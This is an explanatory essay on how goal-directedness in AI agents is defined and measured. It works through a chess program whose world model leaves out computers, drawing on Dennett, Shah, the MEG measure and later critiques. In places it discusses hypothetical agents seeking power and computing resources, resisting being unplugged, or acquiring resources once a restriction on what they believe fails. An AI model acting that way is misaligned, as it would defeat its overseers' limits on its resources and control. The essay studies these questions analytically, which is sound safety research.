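A chess program whose world model leaves out computers will start playing immediately and win 60% of its games, even if it could win 81% by acquiring computing power first. An observer who knew both figures might doubt that the program was trying to win. Its programmers could answer that it tries as hard as it can within the game they described. Shah showed that every policy maximises some utility function, so showing that the program maximises one can't settle the dispute. A useful definition of goal-directedness has to exclude some systems, such as a robot that only twitches, and the main definitions disagree about which ones.

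### Goals as explanations

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that an observer can predict a system in three ways. An observer who takes the physical stance works out what the system will do from its material and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance assumes that the system works as its makers intended. One who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and expects it to do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. Someone predicting a chess computer's move would have to follow electrical signals through billions of transistors if they took the physical stance, but would only have to find a strong move if they took the intentional stance.

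In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), Dennett calls doubts about whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs and desires "misplaced", because his definition requires only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them. A restricted agent easily meets this condition if observers ascribe the right beliefs. For example, someone who credited the chess program with knowledge of only the board and the clock would predict its choice correctly, while someone who assumed it knew about computers would wrongly expect it to acquire computers.

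Later work makes the idea precise in different ways. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compute the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, and accept that this depends on what the observer already knows. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal workings instead of comparing predictions. They check whether those workings are consistent with the system holding beliefs about a hidden world and acting on them in the best way to achieve some goal.

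In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute a goal to a system together with a believed environment, which need not be the real one. This approach fits the chess program, which acts optimally for the goal of winning in a world without computers. But McGregor and colleagues also prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and many systems have several.

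*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an earlier essay by Shah, distinguishes goal-directed agents from others by how they handle new situations. It compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One searches the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table of good moves. They play identically under the usual rules. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Only the searching program seems to have been trying to win, because someone who assumed it had that goal could have predicted how it would play the new game.

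By this standard, a restricted agent is goal-directed over a limited range. A chess engine that searches can cope with any change its programmers can write into its rules. But it does nothing if somebody tries to unplug it, whereas an agent that pursued winning in the wider world might try to stop them. Shah treats seeking power and resources as a likely consequence of pursuing long-term goals, not as part of the definition of goal-directedness, so an agent that doesn't seek resources such as computers could still be goal-directed.

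### Traits and mechanisms

Another AI safety researcher breaks goal-directedness down into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and can affect it.
- Planning: it considers many courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
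- Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

A chess engine plans, judges moves by their outcomes and adapts to its opponent, but it has no self-awareness and its goal is very small in scale. Its fixed ontology lowers its rating on two of the six criteria and has little effect on the other four.

The scale of an agent's actions depends on both its goal and how it thinks about that goal. The researcher gave the example of someone who wants a coffee and could be slightly more certain of getting one by ordering ten. Most people would not do this, even if they did not mind the cost, because they think of the goal as "get a coffee" rather than "maximise the probability that I have coffee". An AI system's goals might be limited in a similar way. If so, it would be normal for the system not to take some extreme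 but useful step, as with any agent that has an ordinary goal.

Other accounts define goal-directedness by a system's internal workings. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an agent is mechanistically goal-directed if its internals separate into a fairly compact goal and a process that optimises for it. Behaviour alone may not reveal this, because a program could solve mazes either by systematic search or by good rules of thumb. The definition deliberately leaves out far-sightedness. A far-sighted agent may be more dangerous than a near-sighted one, but the two can differ mechanically in only a single discount factor.

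An engine with a written winning condition and a search procedure clearly counts as goal-directed. This is true even if its model leaves out computers, since the ignorant and indifferent planners can have the same goal and search procedure and differ only in the model they search through. A trained network is harder to judge because nobody wrote its goal separately from the rest of the network.

### A measure in bits

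In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares how well two hypotheses predict an agent's decisions. One is that the agent pursues a given utility function with some degree of skill, and the other is that it chooses at random.

To cover different degrees of skill, they use a family of model agents with a rationality parameter β. For a single decision d in situation s, the model agent's probability of choosing d is proportional to

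exp(β · E[U | d, s]).

When β is zero, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more reliably, and when β is negative, it prefers worse options. These are the most random policies that achieve each possible level of expected utility, so they build in no other assumptions about the agent. Problems with several decisions use a similar rule that takes later choices into account.

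If π is the real agent's policy, π_β the model agent's, and n_t the number of options at step t, then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(d_t | s_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ].

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but this example uses base 2 to give the score in bits. Suppose an agent with two options chooses the better one 90% of the time. The best-fitting model agent also chooses it 90% of the time, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing gives −1, and the agent's score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. An agent that always chose the better option would score 1 bit, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.

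The score doesn't depend on the units of utility. If the 90% agent were choosing between winning chances of 0.81 and 0.60, the best β would be about 10.5. If a win counted as 100 points instead of 1, the best β would be a hundred times smaller, but the score would be the same. An agent scores 0 for anything it can't affect. Scores can rise with the number of decisions, because a longer record provides more evidence. A player who makes 40 moves, with 30 legal options on each, could score at most 40 · log₂ 30, or about 196 bits.

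When nobody knows the agent's utility function, observers can choose some target variables, try every utility function of those variables, and take the highest score. The choice of variables matters because any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score when the target variables are its own actions. This is Shah's construction again, and MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving the actions out of the target variables. The twitching robot then scores 0 for any target variables that its twitches do not affect.

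They also tested MEG in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. They calculated the best policy for goal regions of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the official goal fell by half, from 37.8 to 18.9 in natural units, because more policies would have done well by luck. But the best score among the utility functions they fitted stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those explained its behaviour better than the official one.

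### One planner, two models

MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss agents with deliberately incomplete models. The scores in the next table come from applying their formula to the three chess planners and the goal of winning, and are not their own results.

| Planner | Choice | Score under its own model | Score under the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Acquires computing power | 1 bit | 1 bit |
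| Ignorant | Plays at once | 1 bit | 1, 0 or −1 bit, depending on the convention |
| Confined | Has only one option | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Under the ignorant planner's own model, playing at once is worth 0.60 and acquiring is worth 0.54. The planner always takes the better option, playing at once, so it scores 1 bit. Under the full model, acquiring is worth 0.81, so the planner always takes the worse option. The published formula still gives it 1 bit because it allows β to be negative, and always taking the worse option is as unlikely to happen by accident as always taking the better one. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that makes the score negative for policies that do worse than random choice, which would give the planner −1. If β cannot be negative, the best fit is β = 0 and the score is 0.

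The last convention seems closest to what people mean when they say that something is not trying to win. But an observer with the full model who searched for the best utility function would find a perfect fit in one where the planner wants not to win. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on imperfect reasoning and inaccurate beliefs, illustrates the same problem with a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. Nobody believes the wasp wants to be in the trap, but that goal predicts its behaviour better than wanting sugar does.

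The essay addresses this with two models. The base model is the observer's own description of the world, and the explainer model is the one the observer ascribes to the agent. Suppose an animal can't tell sweet berries, worth 2 units to it, from poisonous ones, worth −100. If one berry in twenty is poisonous, the average berry is worth 0.95 · 2 − 0.05 · 100, or −3.1, so the animal sensibly avoids them all. An observer who can tell the berries apart might think the animal had no interest in food, but would do better to ascribe to it the right goal and a coarser model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of berry. For the ignorant planner, the explainer model is the one with no computers.

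The disagreement also looks larger in the table than it should because only one choice is scored. Suppose the ignorant planner makes twenty more choices in separate games. Each is between two moves whose chances of winning differ by 0.10, and the planner always picks the better one. Under its own model, it scores the maximum of 21 bits. Under the full model, a single β has to fit all 21 choices, and the best value, about 21.5, gives a score of about 11.3 bits. Passing up the computers lowers the planner's score by nearly half, but "trying to win" still predicts its behaviour much better than chance does.

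The confined planner scores 0 because a decision with only one option provides no evidence about goals. Likewise, an ordinary chess engine has no action that obtains a computer, so observers can't infer anything about its goals from its failure to obtain one.

### Whether the ontology is only the observer's

If the score depends on the model, it may not describe the agent at all. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

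One of their examples is a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. If its goal is to reach the black hole, random movement looks the same as perfect pursuit. They say that whether such a mouse counts as goal-directed depends on the observer's underlying ontology, which might treat all its routes as equivalent or distinguish between them. They also ask how to tell one goal from a slightly more detailed one. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain number of minutes.

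Their objection applies to the chess program, whose moves on the board fit the goals "win" and "win on the hardware provided" equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals may lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow.

A defender can accept much of this. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables and measures the evidence those variables provide. But the score is not arbitrary once someone has stated that choice, because anyone who uses the same decisions, goal and model will calculate the same score. The two models also have different uses. An observer who wants to predict the ignorant planner should use the model without computers, and one who wants to know how well the planner serves a tournament sponsor should use the full model.

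This reply needs some limit on which beliefs an observer may ascribe. Otherwise, an observer could claim that the twitching robot believes twitching will win it a chess game. McGregor and colleagues' result that every system has some interpretation shows how little is ruled out when observers can freely choose both beliefs and goals. For most trained systems and animals, observers have to guess at the ontology. But a restricted agent's designers wrote its ontology down before it acted, so observers have good independent grounds for using it. In this respect, restriction may make the agent's goal easier to identify.

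Researchers can look for a trained system's ontology in its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it navigated text mazes that it could see in full. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover information from the model's internal activity. Using these probes, they recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal, and the model's steps were broadly consistent with this map. Researchers can therefore judge a step against what the model seems to believe, as well as against the real maze.

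Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such searches will find goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways a network can realise the same goal. This result is a reason for caution, but goals are difficult to find in weights, and the maze study instead examined the model's activity while it worked on a task. The study also recovered beliefs and plans, which may be easier to find than goals.

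Rajcic and Søgaard consider the alternative view that these measures are only useful heuristics. They say they are "amenable to this position" if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate. The remaining disagreement is fairly small for a chess program with a published description, but much larger for an agent whose ontology nobody wrote.

### Four test cases

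The table applies the accounts to four systems that all stay within a limited domain.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine that searches | Theorem prover that searches | Person who plays strictly by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Works, but is no easier than the design stance | Predicts strong moves | Predicts which statement it will try to prove | Works well |
| New situations | Fails when the wiring changes | Copes with changes to the game | Copes with new theorems | Copes with most changes |
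| Six traits | Hardly any | Strong planning, tiny scale | Strong planning, tiny scale | All six, with limits on this goal |
| Separate goal and optimiser | A set temperature but no search | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| MEG | Up to 1 bit per decision | High for winning | High for proving what someone requests | High for winning fairly |

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether thermostats are agents. Some count any simple feedback system as an agent, while others say a thermostat only behaves as if it were one. McGregor and colleagues think a theory should explain this apparent agency even if the sceptics are right. Under MEG, a thermostat that always switches the heating correctly scores 1 bit per decision if the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese gets the same score, while a thermostat that never turns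 the heating off scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues compare their measure with an earlier definition by Zachary Kenton and others, on which an agent is something that adapts its behaviour when the workings of its environment change. The thermostat fails this test because, if an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake, it will cool the room whenever the room is cold. A chess engine adapts to rule changes that its programmers enter, but not to a change in what computers can do for it.

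Observers can easily overlook a goal, as the theorem prover shows. Suppose people ask it for theorem A half the time and theorem B the other half, and it always works on the one they requested. It scores 0 bits for "prove A", since it works on A only half the time and its choice doesn't depend on how useful A is under that goal. It scores 1 bit for "prove whatever the user requests". MacDermott and colleagues note that for such agents, the target variables have to include the instruction.

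A theorem prover that searches for valid steps seems at least as goal-directed as a chess engine, and it handles a much wider variety of problems. But if its ontology contained only statements and rules of inference, it would do nothing to obtain a second processor. So a system can solve a wide variety of problems within a domain without pursuing anything outside it, at least when its ontology is supplied.

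People who play a game by the rules are the hardest case for the view that declining outside help shows a lack of goals. They know that a hidden computer would help them win, they are self-aware, they plan, and they may want very badly to win. Nobody would ordinarily call them less goal-directed than someone who cheats. However, it may be impossible to find a separate goal in their brains. Shah points out that many people pursue goals although no goal is "baked into the brain", so the mechanistic account risks excluding the clearest example of a goal-directed agent.

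### The argument that chess bots have no goals

The online essay *Chess bots do not have goals* argues against calling chess engines goal-directed. A bot receives no reward for winning once its training is over, and it may not even represent successive positions as parts of the same game. No matter how large its network is or how long it was trained, it doesn't protest at illegal moves, set traps for weaker opponents or look for more games to win.

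The central argument concerns utility functions. Many of them look like "trying to win" as long as the bot can make only legal moves, but few of those look like it in the wider world. Suppose x is the result of the game and y is everything outside it, and take any utility function of the form

U(x, y) = x + g(y).

If the bot's legal moves do not affect y, then g(y) is the same whichever move it makes, so g does not influence its choice. The bot would play the same chess whether g rewarded seizing computers, punished it or ignored it. For example, a penalty of 0.3 for taking computers would reduce the value of acquiring them from 0.81 to 0.51, so an agent with that utility function would play at once instead of acquiring them. No record of the bot's games could reveal the penalty. The essay adds that training cannot favour the version that extends to the real world, since any part of the network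 that considered the real world would not help the bot play legal chess.

The mathematics is right, and it is a good reason not to predict from a bot's chess that it would seize computers if it could. But it shows that the bot's play leaves the wider goal undetermined, not that the bot has no goal. The essay's author grants that "trying to win" explains the bot's moves very well within chess. The author counts an agent as goal-oriented only if its utility function has a simple description, and thinks the bot fails this test because it ignores many useful actions in the real world, "not for a lack of intelligence". But an ordinary engine doesn't ignore those actions as a person might, because it has neither the information nor the means to take them. It is in the same position as the confined planner.

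A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues supports the more modest reading. If an agent's decisions affect one variable only through another, the agent's goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. An engine's moves affect prize money only through the results of its games, so no goal about prize money can score higher than the best goal about results. Observers therefore don't need to ascribe a goal about prize money to the engine.

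A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that chess systems are safe because they are narrow, not because they lack goals. If a system has few possible outputs, people could in principle list them all and check that none is dangerous, which they can't do for a general system. The author answered that narrow training matters more than the number of outputs. On this view, a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without acquiring any desire to win.

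The staff member and the author came closer to agreeing about theorem provers. The staff member guessed that the great majority are basically safe even under strong optimisation, but could imagine ways of building one that might generalise dangerously. The author thought a prover could be very useful and safe without being goal-oriented in the author's sense. They disagreed more about the word "goal-oriented" than about what a prover would do. A designer may find it more useful to say that the prover has a goal about proofs, and that its behaviour as a prover is no evidence of a goal about anything else.

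### Why an agent might decline useful resources

An agent that turns down useful resources might have no goal, a narrower goal than observers assumed, or a false belief about what the resources would do. Any of these can lead to the same choice, but what would change that choice depends on which explanation is correct.

The ignorant planner responds to changes in how well its options serve its goal, which an agent without a goal, such as a robot that only twitches, would not do. If playing at once carried a 20% risk of forfeiting the game, the planner would value it at 0.8 · 0.6, or 0.48, and would choose instead to acquire computing power, which it values at 0.54. It would be making the right choice for the wrong reason.

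The person who plays by the rules may have the narrower goal of winning unaided, which a hidden computer can't help them achieve however much it improves their moves. But a single refusal to use the computer doesn't establish this. Someone who values a win at 1 and subtracts 0.3 for cheating would also refuse help that raised their chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.81, because the gain is only 0.21. They would accept help that raised it to 0.99, a gain of 0.39. Observers can therefore distinguish the two people by offering more effective help.

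Making computing power more useful would not tempt the ignorant planner, because its calculation leaves out the real benefit. It could therefore look like a person of perfect integrity, but it refuses computers because it wrongly predicts that acquiring them would lower its chance of winning. That prediction can reasonably be called a false belief, although the planner has no beliefs about computers as such. If it could learn its true chance of winning with computers, it would acquire them at once.

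An agent that uses counterfactual planning could make the same choice without the mistake, because its plans leave out the benefit of extra computing power even if it knows about it. Telling it about the benefit would therefore not change its choice. Its goal is probably best described as "win as if extra computing power did not help". This agent and the ignorant planner have the same policy, so they get the same MEG score under any given model. We could tell them apart only by examining their internal workings or by running an experiment that changes what they know.

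Arghal and colleagues observed a similar ambiguity in their mazes. In one version, a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model always collected it. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted steps went towards it. Its route does not show whether it had some tendency to collect keys for their own sake or wrongly treated this one as useful. Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Alexis Bellot and others that differences between an agent's model of its environment and the real environment limit what observers can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Designers deliberately create such a difference when they restrict an agent's ontology.

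The distinction matters most if the restriction fails. An agent that holds back because of a false belief will stop holding back when it learns the truth, whereas an agent whose goal excludes outside help has no reason to change. The better the first agent is at pursuing its goal, the sooner it will use what it has learned. Designers who want the restriction to last therefore have to either build it into the agent's goal or make sure that the agent never learns the truth.
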